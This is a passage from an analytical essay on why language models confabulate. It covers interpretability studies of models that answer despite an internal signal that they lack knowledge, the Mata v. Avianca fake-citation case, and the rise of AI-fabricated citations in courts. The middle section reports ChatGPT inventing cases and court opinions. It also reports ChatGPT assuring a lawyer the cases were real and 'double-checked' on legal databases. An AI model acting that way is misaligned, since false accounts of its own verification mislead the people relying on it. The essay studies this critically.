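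A Polish study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), also separates familiarity from accuracy. It tested four versions of the Polish model Bielik on famous, obscure and invented names. A simple classifier using the models' hidden states could distinguish the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly, and did so equally well for the smallest and largest models. But the smallest model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five of its attempts, and the largest managed 19. The grading was strict and penalized some answers that a length limit had cut short. Under looser grading, the counts were 6 and 33.

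The signal also had almost no effect on what Bielik wrote. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented, the four models refused twice and hedged once.

Whether a model declines to answer can also depend on the kind of fact requested. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about 3,000 invented subjects. One model placed a made-up star, Bolo-03459, in Scorpius. The models invented answers more often for relations in which a single simple formula can approximately convert the hidden state for the subject into the hidden state for the answer. Such a formula works well for a star's constellation and less well for a company's chief executive. Lu and colleagues suggest that it lets a model produce a plausible answer even when the model has stored nothing about the subject. They found a correlation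 across 15 relations but did not test what caused it.

### What reasoning models report

Models that reason before they answer have more opportunity to notice and report gaps in their knowledge. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two such models answer factual questions and state their confidence from 1 to 100. They also fitted a probe, a simple formula that estimates the chance of a correct answer from the model's hidden state just before the answer. On the hardest questions, Qwen3-14B was right 7% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by 66 points on average, while the probe's estimate was off by less than 8.

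Training a model on reasoning texts in which the probe's estimate replaced the stated confidence reduced the average gap on new question sets from 54 points to 11. So a model can learn to report this signal, but the signal is limited. In one example, Qwen named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The probe's estimate was 66, which was still too high because the right answer is Glasgow. The probe mainly distinguished questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, and was much worse at picking the right answer from several attempts at the same question.

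A model's stated confidence may be a better guide to whether it will stand by an answer than to whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. In a separate step, the models chose whether to show the answer to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, and the pattern held in four reasoning models and four others.

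Researchers disagree about how much reasoning helps. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yoon and colleagues as finding that reasoning models' stated confidence is well calibrated. Xi and colleagues cite the same study for the weaker claim that reasoning reduces the error in stated confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of replies with three internal measures of uncertainty and found that reasoning does not automatically make them match.

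Most users never ask a model for a numerical estimate of its confidence, so they can judge it only from the wording of the answer. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64% of the time and those without one 40% of the time, so a hedge is a useful warning, but its absence is little reassurance.

### A signal that fails to control the answer

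Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested whether models lack a signal that they do not know the answer or fail to act on it. They gave ten models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before each reply, they took the model's score for the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely token that would begin an abstention. A positive difference means the model is about to answer.

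The difference tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models did contain relevant information. However, the difference was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions. The components that push toward answering were concentrated in earlier layers, and those that push toward abstaining tended to act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. Amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold cut false attempts from 30% to 20% but raised needless refusals from 32% to 42%.

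A small classifier that read the same components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own scores, and reduced needless refusals to 13%. Nguyen and colleagues call this a "control failure rather than a knowledge failure". The improvement supports this view, since the classifier used information that the models already had. But it still chose wrongly on about one question in five, and the study left out false answers to questions that do have answers, where Cheang and colleagues found the signal weakest.

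The order of events also differs from that in Claude, where refusal is the default and a familiar name suppresses it. Differences in training or methods may explain this. Nearly all the studies of models' internal workings used models with at most 35 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and many used far smaller ones. Outsiders can't examine the leading commercial models of late 2026 in this way, and those models may use such signals better.

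On this evidence, confabulation has at least two causes. When a model invents a biography for someone it has no record of, there is usually a signal that it lacks the information, but the signal fails to control the answer. There is little such signal when a model gives Obama the wrong birthplace, because the subject is familiar and the same process produces true and false answers.

An invented court case probably involves some of each. Everything in the legal problem behind *Varghese* was real and widely discussed, so a check for unfamiliar names would probably have found nothing wrong with the question. The model invented details such as the page number only after it had begun to answer. Asking the question again might have exposed them by producing a different case.

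## What early users and the lawyers in Mata v. Avianca believed

The third claim is that fictional computers led early users and lawyers to trust citations that language models had made up. To test it, we need to know what these people believed about the models and where those beliefs came from. Records from 2022 and 2023 often document the first but rarely the second.

### Users outside the courts

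In mid-November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released a language model for scientists called Galactica. *Galactica* (2022), the paper introducing it, presents the model as a tool for "automatically organizing science" and stresses that its training text was carefully selected, which reflects the old assumption that good input leads to good output. The public demo lasted three days. VentureBeat (2023) reports that Meta withdrew it after an outcry over plausible but false answers. According to Vice, these included citations that credited real researchers with nonexistent papers.

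Many of the complaints came from academics. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked about things he knew and found the answers wrong or biased, though they "sounded right and authoritative". Critics like Black did not trust the model, but we can't infer from their reaction what a less expert user would have believed.

Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat that people had expected Galactica to be a finished product that could write their papers, when it was only a research project. Ross Taylor, who worked on the model, wrote in a comment quoted on Willison's weblog (2023) that the demo's four disclaimers about hallucinations "didn't work". Both were explaining the failure of their own launch, and neither showed that anyone had read the disclaimers and still trusted the model.

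One reaction connected trust with science fiction. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Mark Riedl, an AI professor at Georgia Tech, who suggested that Meta shouldn't name a model after the Encyclopedia Galactica unless people could trust it as a source of knowledge. The Encyclopedia Galactica is a reference work in Asimov's *Foundation* stories, not a talking computer. Riedl was worried that the name implied the model was reliable, and he evidently did not believe it was.

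In February 2023 Google advertised its chatbot, Bard, with an answer that contained a factual error. Asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope a parent could tell a nine-year-old about, Bard answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile had photographed one in 2004. Either nobody at Google checked the answer or whoever did found it plausible. Google's staff had more reason than most people to know that language models make mistakes, so the episode looks more like carelessness than faith in computers.

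The early version of ChatGPT could not open web pages, but when users pasted in a web address and asked for a summary, it often guessed one from the words in the address. Willison warned about this in March 2023. These users evidently believed that the program had fetched the page, as a browser would. They were wrong about what it was connected to, but they need not have thought it infallible, since someone can believe that a program has read an article and still expect it to get a few details wrong.

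Around the same time, librarians began to receive requests for nonexistent articles from people who had found the references in ChatGPT's answers. The Guardian received a similar inquiry about an article it had supposedly published. The journalist credited with it could not remember writing it but thought the headline sounded right. People who ask for an article believe that it exists, but they also want to see it. They would do the same with a reference in a printed bibliography, so their requests are weak evidence of how they viewed computers.

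### How the fake cases reached the court

*Mata v. Avianca* left a much fuller record. P. Kevin Castel, the federal judge in Manhattan who heard the case, used the lawyers' sworn statements, their testimony and the chat history to reconstruct what they had done. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), he also explained which parts of their story he did not believe.

Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on an Avianca flight to New York in August 2019. He sued in 2020, but the airline's bankruptcy put the suit on hold. The two sides later agreed to drop it so that he could file again, which he did in February 2022. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the new suit because the Montreal Convention allows only two years to sue. Mata's lawyers wanted court decisions showing that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

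Steven Schwartz did the research. He had practiced for about thirty years, mainly on injury claims in New York's state courts, and was not admitted to the federal court that now had the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the papers. Their firm subscribed to the research database Fastcase but not to its more expensive rivals, Westlaw and LexisNexis. When Schwartz tried to search for federal cases on Fastcase, he could not. The firm later learned that a billing error had cut off that part of its subscription, according to *Memorandum of Law* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023), the brief in which lawyers for Schwartz and the firm argued against sanctions.

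Schwartz then asked ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" ("tolled" means paused). The reply included a caveat that the answer depended on the country where the suit was filed, then stated that bankruptcy did pause the time limit. It cited no cases. Schwartz asked for case law, then for specific holdings, then for "more cases", and in Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up". The invented cases included *Varghese* and several others.

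The brief went to the court on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they had been "unable to locate" most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support the argument. Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, quotes Avianca's lawyers as saying they could not find *Varghese* or any case "bearing any resemblance to it". They also put the names of seven decisions in quotation marks, which Castel took to imply that the cases did not exist.

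LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but the firm did not withdraw the brief. Castel searched for the cases, could not find several, and on April 11 and 12 ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine. Schwartz was away at the time, but LoDuca asked for more time by saying that he himself was on vacation.

### The return to ChatGPT

On April 25 the firm submitted eight of the nine cases. Two were real and came from Fastcase. For the other six, Schwartz had gone back to ChatGPT and asked for copies, and it had produced what looked like parts of court opinions. LoDuca's affidavit attributed the documents to an unnamed "online database". Willison noticed that five of the attachments were scanned screenshots that still showed a button from ChatGPT's screen.

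The invented opinions had the right kind of heading and named real judges, but a careful reader would notice faults in them. *Varghese* begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, whose airline had overbooked his flight from Bangkok. He files for one kind of bankruptcy and later appears to be in another. The text stops without a conclusion. Another opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent.

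Avianca's lawyers searched again and reported that they could not find the two supposed appeals court decisions, *Varghese* and *Miller v. United Airlines*, on Westlaw or in the federal courts' docket system. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit told the court that nobody named Varghese had been a party to a case there since its electronic records began in 2010. On May 4 Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why the court should not punish him. Three weeks later Schwartz admitted that six of the cases had come from ChatGPT.

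He attached screenshots in which he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases were fake. According to the replies, the cases were real and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis. One included an apology for the confusion and a claim that the program had found *Varghese* "upon double-checking", though Willison pointed out that ChatGPT could not double-check anything.

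ChatGPT also used the language of searching when it failed to recognize a real case. When the National Institute of Military Justice (NIMJ) entered "Solorio v. United States", a 1987 Supreme Court decision, ChatGPT replied that it "couldn't find any specific information" about such a case. It had not run a search, but the reply looks like one from a lookup system that found no match. A user who saw replies like these could easily conclude that the chatbot was consulting a database.

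Schwartz and LoDuca testified on June 8. The Associated Press reporter Neumeister (2023) wrote that the two lawyers blamed ChatGPT for tricking them, and Maulsby and colleagues had written that it would "in essence, defraud" Schwartz. Both verbs imply that the program intended to deceive and that the lawyer was its victim. Castel instead held the lawyers responsible, because their job includes checking what they file. On June 22 he imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to send his decision to Mata and to every judge named on a fake opinion. He did not require an apology because he thought a forced one would not be sincere. Law360's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023) reports that they apologized to Mata and seven judges in July.

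### A "super search engine"

Schwartz told the court that he had "falsely assumed" ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". In his June 6 declaration, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* reproduces at length, he wrote that he thought it took search queries and answered in ordinary language from publicly available information. He said he had used it as he would any legal database, starting with a broad question and then narrowing it.

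The chat history fits this account. "Show me specific holdings" is a natural command for a machine that retrieves documents. Schwartz still referred to ChatGPT as a search tool when he described discovering the problem. He wrote that when he read the order of May 4, he realized that there must be a "major flaw with the search aspects" of the program.

This confusion was predictable. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, Bender and Shah criticized the use of language models as search engines, according to The Decoder.

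Schwartz also testified to a "false perception" that ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". This is closer to the infallible-computer trope, since a machine that never gives false answers would never invent a case. But Schwartz could have formed the same belief from using legal databases. Fastcase can miss a decision or return an irrelevant one, but it doesn't invent cases. A lawyer who expected the same of ChatGPT would trust its citations without believing that computers are always right.

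Schwartz made a broader statement in his first affidavit, from May 25. According to KSL's *Lawyer apologizes for fake court citations from ChatGPT*, he said of ChatGPT that he "was unaware of the possibility that its content could be false". Taken literally, this is nearly the trope of the infallible computer. However, it would be a strange belief about a search engine, which finds false web pages as well as true ones, and his later statements were mostly about whether ChatGPT could make up cases.

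Schwartz also seems to have expected ChatGPT to tell him if it found nothing, because he took each citation as a sign that it had found a case. The science fiction trope and experience with databases would both explain this expectation, since fictional computers such as the one in *Darmok* often work as lookup systems.

Schwartz looked for *Varghese* elsewhere and could not find it. He recalled thinking that "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere" and that perhaps the decision was unpublished or hard to get. Weiser and Schweber (2023) reported in *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* that he told the court he had believed ChatGPT had greater reach than standard databases. Someone might compare two databases of different sizes this way without thinking the larger one infallible.

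His reasoning was partly sound, because he knew his own access was limited. But the failed searches were still evidence, and he gave them almost no weight.

The explanation that the case might be unpublished was much weaker. *Varghese* was cited to the *Federal Reporter*, so a real case with that citation would have been published. When Judge Castel raised this, Schwartz said he had thought "F.3d" meant "federal district, third department". Castel did not believe that a litigator with thirty years' experience would think this, and noted that Schwartz later agreed that the abbreviation referred to the *Federal Reporter*.

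Other things Schwartz did fit the trope poorly. According to the chat history, he began by asking ChatGPT to argue for one side. Someone who believed in an all-knowing computer would more naturally have asked it whether the claim was too late. Matthew Russell Lee, a reporter who posted notes from the courtroom, recorded the judge asking whether Schwartz had wanted to know what the law was or only to find support for his position. In *Lawyer Suing Avianca Used ChatGPT Which Invented 6 Cases*, Lee reports that Schwartz said he had asked for "its analysis", which doesn't match his first prompt.

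Schwartz also checked some of ChatGPT's answers, which he would have had no reason to do if he believed it was infallible. He confirmed two of its cases on Fastcase and, according to Lee's notes, said that he looked up a judge. These checks could mislead him because a list of citations can mix real cases with invented ones, and the fake opinions named real judges.

LoDuca signed the filing that contained the fake citations. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years, assumed that Schwartz's research was reliable, and testified that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus. His trust in Schwartz is enough to explain why he signed, whatever he believed about computers.

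### Whether the record mentions science fiction

Science fiction does not come up in Castel's order, the brief by Maulsby and colleagues, the parts of Schwartz's declaration that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, or the accounts of the hearing by Lee and by Weiser and Schweber. The order's one allusion to fiction is a footnote quoting the Hatter's remark to Alice, in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, that "it's very easy to take more than nothing". Castel was responding to Schwartz's written statement that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" his legal research. At the hearing, Schwartz conceded that he had done no other research, apart from a failed attempt on Fastcase.

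This silence is only weak evidence against the third claim. The court had to decide whether the lawyers had acted in good faith, and mentioning science fiction such as *Star Trek* would not have helped them much. People also may not know where their assumptions about machines come from, so Schwartz might have left fiction out even if it had influenced him.

He did name two other sources: his college-aged children and articles about the benefits of AI for law and business. Maulsby and colleagues gave the court a sample of such articles from early 2023 and said that some predicted the end of legal research as lawyers knew it. The journalists who wrote them might have picked up the trope from fiction and passed it on, but nobody in the case offered any evidence of this.

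ChatGPT's homepage warned at the time that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information". Maulsby and colleagues argued that this warning could apply to virtually any web search and would not lead a reasonable person to expect invented cases. I think they were right about the wording, but not about how much it excused the lawyers.

A reader who thinks the program is a search engine will assume that "incorrect information" means errors in the pages it finds. Willison doubted that users read such warnings at all.

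### Honest mistake or bad faith

Schwartz had a strong incentive to describe his misunderstanding as complete. When an opposing party asks for sanctions under the federal rule on court filings, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the filing and can be punished for an unreasonable mistake. Here the judge had raised the matter himself, so Schwartz did not get the 21 days, but the judge had to find "subjective bad faith". Maulsby and colleagues argued that this required Schwartz to have known that the cases were fake. The less he had understood about ChatGPT, the stronger his defense would be, so he might have said that he had taken it for a search engine whether or not that was true.

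Schwartz gave two accounts of ChatGPT's assurances that the cases were real. His May affidavit presented them as if they had helped persuade him. In his June declaration, he said that he had asked ChatGPT about the cases only after the court's order of May 4, when he already "highly suspected" that *Varghese* was fake. He took the answer as confirmation that ChatGPT was responding "without regard for the truth", which is close to the definition of soft bullshit in "ChatGPT is bullshit".

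The brief by Maulsby and colleagues gives conflicting accounts of what Schwartz believed when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. In one passage he already understands that the case does not exist, and in another he sees no need to doubt ChatGPT's assurance that it does. If he asked before filing and believed the reply, he was trusting the program to tell the truth, which would be the best evidence in *Mata* for the trope of the infallible computer. If he asked in May, he was testing a program he no longer trusted. Castel noted that the affidavit did not date the questions, and counted the changing explanations as evidence of bad faith.

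The chat history is better evidence of what Schwartz believed at the start, because he typed those requests before anyone had challenged the cases. Some of his admissions are also credible because they hurt him, such as his testimony that he had looked for *Varghese* and not found it. Maulsby and colleagues argued, reasonably, that any lawyer would know the other side would quickly uncover such a fraud. Castel found that nobody had submitted the fake cases for financial gain or out of personal animus.

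The documents filed in April are harder to explain as an innocent mistake. On May 27 Willison tried to make ChatGPT expand the *Varghese* citation into a full description and found it surprisingly difficult to avoid obvious warnings. He wondered whether the first citations had been a mistake and the opinions were a deliberate attempt to cover it up. But he acknowledged that the program might have changed since March, and the chat history that Schwartz filed in June shows ChatGPT answering such requests with "Certainly!" and an excerpt.

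An omission in the April affidavit, however, counts against Schwartz. The affidavit disclosed that the firm could not find *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, the ninth case the judge had asked for, even though ChatGPT had earlier produced an excerpt of it. It did not disclose that Schwartz had also looked for *Varghese*, which cites *Zicherman*, and failed to find it.

Castel based his finding of bad faith against Schwartz on this affidavit and Schwartz's later statements, not on the decision to use ChatGPT. He relied on conscious avoidance, which applies when people know that something is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. By April 25 Schwartz had read Avianca's reply, knew that the judge could not find the cases, and had failed to find *Varghese* himself. Schwartz claimed that he still could not imagine ChatGPT inventing cases, which Castel called "highly dubious." Castel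 found that LoDuca had also acted in bad faith by signing the brief without any inquiry, swearing to an affidavit he had no basis for, and lying about the vacation.

The judge's findings are consistent with an honest mistake in the original brief. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply of March 15. A sincere belief that ChatGPT was a search engine explains the March 1 filing fairly well, but it explains their later conduct less well with each failed search. If science fiction influenced Schwartz, it most likely did so before March 1, but his experience with legal databases is enough to explain what he did then.

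## Fabricated citations in court since 2023

When *Mata v. Avianca* became news in May 2023, Willison suspected that the story would spread far enough to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, but two years later called that assumption naive. The prediction still suggests a test of the third claim. If lawyers trusted fabricated citations mainly because they had a false picture of computers, publicity about invented cases should have corrected that picture, whatever its source, and made the errors rarer.

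Lawyers had plenty of warnings. The American Bar Association published a formal opinion on generative AI in July 2024, and *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists similar guidance from Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina. According to TechNewsWorld, more than 300 federal judges have adopted orders or local rules on AI in filings.

### What the main database counts

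The most complete record of these errors is a database started in April 2025 by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at HEC Paris. It covers cases since 2023 and listed 2,334 of them in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Each entry is a court's decision, so the database omits fake citations that no judge wrote about. According to its page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. An entry need not involve a penalty. The legal data company Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction.

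The table combines two counts of the American entries. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, counted all of them in late July 2026, and on October 12 Vaquill counted those involving a lawyer.

| Year of decision | All US entries (July count) | US entries involving a lawyer (October count) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 so far | 668 | 361 |

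The prediction appears to have failed badly. Other countries show a similar rise. A Canadian database lists seven decisions from 2024, 87 from 2025 and 74 from roughly the first half of 2026, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

Most of the people in these records are not lawyers. By Vaquill's count, people representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in October, and in Canada their share was 81%. They can be roughly compared with lawyers, who received most of the warnings. Liu and colleagues note in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that the instructions courts give to people without a lawyer do not mention AI or invented citations.

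Lawyers' share of the American entries rose from 36% in 2023 to 38% in 2024 and about 40% in 2025, though it should have fallen if the warnings had worked well. Their share of the whole database was 39% in October 2026. The 2023 and 2024 figures rest on very few cases, and lawyers may have taken up AI faster than other litigants, which would hide an improvement. Still, there is no evidence in these figures that lawyers, who were better informed, learned faster than other litigants.

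### The fall in 2026

The number of cases worldwide each quarter may have passed its peak. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline and calls hallucinations "mostly a technical issue". He doubts that they were ever a major problem for the courts, since he does not think there are that many cases.

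Some of the fall is probably an artifact of decisions being added to the database late. In May 2026 Charlotin described a plateau of 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, as Melendez (2026) reported in *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. The counts for the first two quarters are now well above that. At the end of December 2025 the database held an estimated 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the 2026 quarters from the November total leaves 944 from earlier years, so Charlotin must have found more than 200 of those after December. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

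The rate of new cases involving American lawyers also shows little sign of falling. A federal appeals court cited Charlotin's count of 239 such cases in February 2026, and a Florida court cited his count of 497 in August, an increase of about 1.5 entries a day. Vaquill counted 587 in October, which implies about 1.4 new entries a day since August, though Vaquill may have defined the group slightly differently.

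If Charlotin is right about the cause, the fall is weak evidence of what lawyers believe, because a lawyer who never checks citations will file fewer fake ones when the model invents fewer. Liu and colleagues found no consistent improvement in the free versions of ChatGPT, but the newest model they tested dates from November 2025, so their results can't settle what happened in 2026.

### Lawyers on both sides

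*Withers v. City of Aberdeen* began as a dispute over legal fees between a Louisiana lawyer and a city in Mississippi. The city's lawyers cited four nonexistent cases and the other side cited two. Neither side noticed the other's fabricated citations. Judge Sharion Aycock's court, the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, found them while reviewing the briefs, according to its sanctions order.

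Kathleen Wilson, who practices alone, had written the plaintiff's brief with a drafting program called First Drafts. She told the court in January 2026 that she had not known AI could produce hallucinated cases, or even what a hallucinated case was. Aycock did not believe her. Wilson certainly knew about hallucinated cases after that hearing, but in March she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that contained nonexistent cases and statutes. She admitted there too that she had not checked what the AI wrote.

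The Star's *Lawyers barred for AI-generated citations to fake cases* (2026) reports that Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case in June and fined them. She also barred Wilson and the city's lead lawyer, Kathryn Williams, from her district for two years. The other two, local lawyers who had signed the briefs without reviewing them, said they did not know their colleagues were using AI.

### Real cases with invented contents

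The cases cited in *Mata* did not exist, but in *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Association* (August 2026), Judge Rothstein-Youakim of a Florida appeals court described 46 hallucinations in two briefs by the lawyer Kenneth Keefe, nearly all of which involved real cases. Keefe repeatedly cited one two-page opinion, about whether a complaint was adequate, for rules it does not contain. He used another, which decided whether a houseboat qualified for a homestead exemption, as authority on the rights of people who buy property in good faith.

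The bank's lawyers pointed out two of these problems in their reply. Keefe's next brief contained fifteen more hallucinations, including one case that did not exist. When the court demanded an explanation, he replied more than a month later that he "did not fully appreciate" that AI tools could generate inaccurate or nonexistent citations. The court answered that, three years after *Mata*, "it defies belief for a practicing attorney to plead ignorance" of the risk. It fined him $1,500, ordered him to pay part of the bank's legal fees and referred him to the Florida Bar.

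A lookup system would have accepted most of Keefe's citations, because the cases exist at the pages he gave. Rothstein-Youakim quotes a federal appeals court's warning that such errors are "more likely to go unnoticed by attorneys and judges" than invented cases.

### Dishonesty after discovery

The Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, on November 24, 2026. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), she had cited four nonexistent cases in a lawsuit against the city. When a federal judge told her to produce them, she filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing she offered three other cases, some with similar names, and did not admit using AI until the judge asked her directly.

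Hallucinations were only part of the reason for her suspension. She had also neglected other clients, two of whom won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, and had not paid any of the court-ordered penalties.

Her response to the judge resembles Schwartz's return to ChatGPT for copies of the cases, but it can't show what she believed when she wrote the brief. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 resolved cases involving American lawyers. Serious consequences were more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations or blamed others, and much less common when they promptly admitted the error.

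### England, and two American judges

England's best-known decision is *Ayinde*, from June 2025. A barrister had cited five nonexistent cases on behalf of a homeless client. She denied using AI to prepare the claim but said she might have relied on AI summaries in ordinary web searches without realizing it. The High Court rejected her account. In a second case heard at the same time, a solicitor had cited eighteen nonexistent cases after relying on his client's legal research. The judges concluded that guidance alone was not enough to stop the misuse of AI.

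Lawyers kept citing invented cases despite the warnings. In a dispute reported in November 2026, a senior Crown prosecutor cited one that apparently came from an AI answer in an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). Schwartz had mistaken a chatbot for a search engine. Search engines now put generated text above their results, so a lawyer who knows not to trust ChatGPT can make much the same mistake without opening it.

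Judges have also made these errors. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers noticed false quotations and other errors. Neals later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate told it that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Neals's chambers prohibited using AI for this work.

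### The reasons lawyers give

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* draws on explanations that lawyers gave to courts, mostly in 2025. These explanations fall into a few overlapping groups.

Many lawyers said they did not know that the AI tool they used could invent cases. A California lawyer fined $10,000 said he had not known that AI frequently fabricates sources. A New York lawyer said the same but also blamed vertigo and malware. This excuse helped lawyers more in 2023 than it does now. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that if ignorance had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". Lawyers may therefore plead ignorance less often from now on, even if they know no more about the tools than before.

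Other lawyers trusted a product made for their profession. One in Louisiana said she had verified her citations with Westlaw Precision without understanding that it included AI-assisted research. Another, in Washington, DC, had switched to Lexis after twenty years with Westlaw. He or she had never had a problem with the Lexis AI tool and ignored the warning that came with it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author had taken statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These lawyers did have a false picture of a computer, but judging by their explanations, it came from their trust in a familiar brand whose older products were lookup systems. The vendors' marketing encouraged the mistake.

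Only 117 of the 587 entries for American lawyers in Vaquill's count name the AI tool used, so little is known about which tools were involved. About half of the 117 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a legal product.

According to 404 Media, the lawyers' most common excuse was that an assistant was responsible. A Florida lawyer who lacked experience with appeals had hired a freelance paralegal to help draft a brief, then filed it without reviewing the authorities it cited. A Texas lawyer who still used a dictation phone blamed a law clerk. If these accounts are true, the lawyers trusted a person, as LoDuca did in *Mata*, and had no opinion about the computer's answers.

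Lawyers also often cited deadlines and personal crises. An Indiana lawyer said he had three days to file a brief, and a New York lawyer had recently lost her husband. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 cases involving American lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms had no more than 25 lawyers and half were solo practices. Small firms have fewer people to check a brief, but they also make up most law firms, so these figures do not show that their lawyers are more careless.

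In all these cases, nobody had properly checked the final filing. A deadline or ignorance may explain the missing check, but the lawyers giving these explanations have a strong interest in how the judge sees them. Neither Pfefferkorn's study nor Feldman's measures how common each reason is. Pfefferkorn coded the firms, the parties and the tools, and Feldman coded what lawyers did after the fabrications were discovered. Pfefferkorn writes that in many cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be wrong, but gives no number.

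### Errors by people who knew

The clearest evidence against a simple false belief as the explanation comes from lawyers who repeated the error after learning of the danger firsthand. They include Kathleen Wilson and an Alabama lawyer whom the state's supreme court sanctioned in April 2026. The Alabama lawyer had promised not to cite invented cases again and then, as a justice noted, did so "at the end of the very next sentence", according to Melendez.

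Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appear in more than one case. These repeat appearances are weaker evidence, because some of the filings may have come before anyone had confronted the lawyers. One of the five was in trouble four times within 30 days.

Even a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee filed a brief that quoted passages not in the cited decisions. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, according to Brinsa in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. When the lawyer learned of the error, he only deleted the quotation marks and kept his false description of what the courts had held. The court fined him $2,500.

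These cases show that false belief is not the only cause, but they don't show how common the other causes are. They also can't separate automation bias from ordinary carelessness, because the court file records only that nobody checked, and a careless lawyer would have skipped the check whatever the source. Many lawyers signed a colleague's or paralegal's draft without reading it, which is a reason to suspect carelessness, since they trusted people just as much.

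### Wider use, better detection and the missing denominator

The count could be rising even if warnings have worked on almost every lawyer. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers. If publicity had permanently stopped 99% of them from filing unchecked AI citations, 13,000 would remain, more than twenty times the number of lawyer entries in the database. Lawyers who missed the news could account for all of the few hundred new cases each year.

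More people also use the tools, and they use them for more of their work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, said in 2026 that they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Entries involving American lawyers were meanwhile on course to more than double. If summer associates resemble other lawyers, which is doubtful, the increase in the share of users is too small to explain the rise by itself. The survey also does not measure how many briefs each person drafts with AI. Liu and colleagues add that newer models put more citations in each document, which creates more chances for error.

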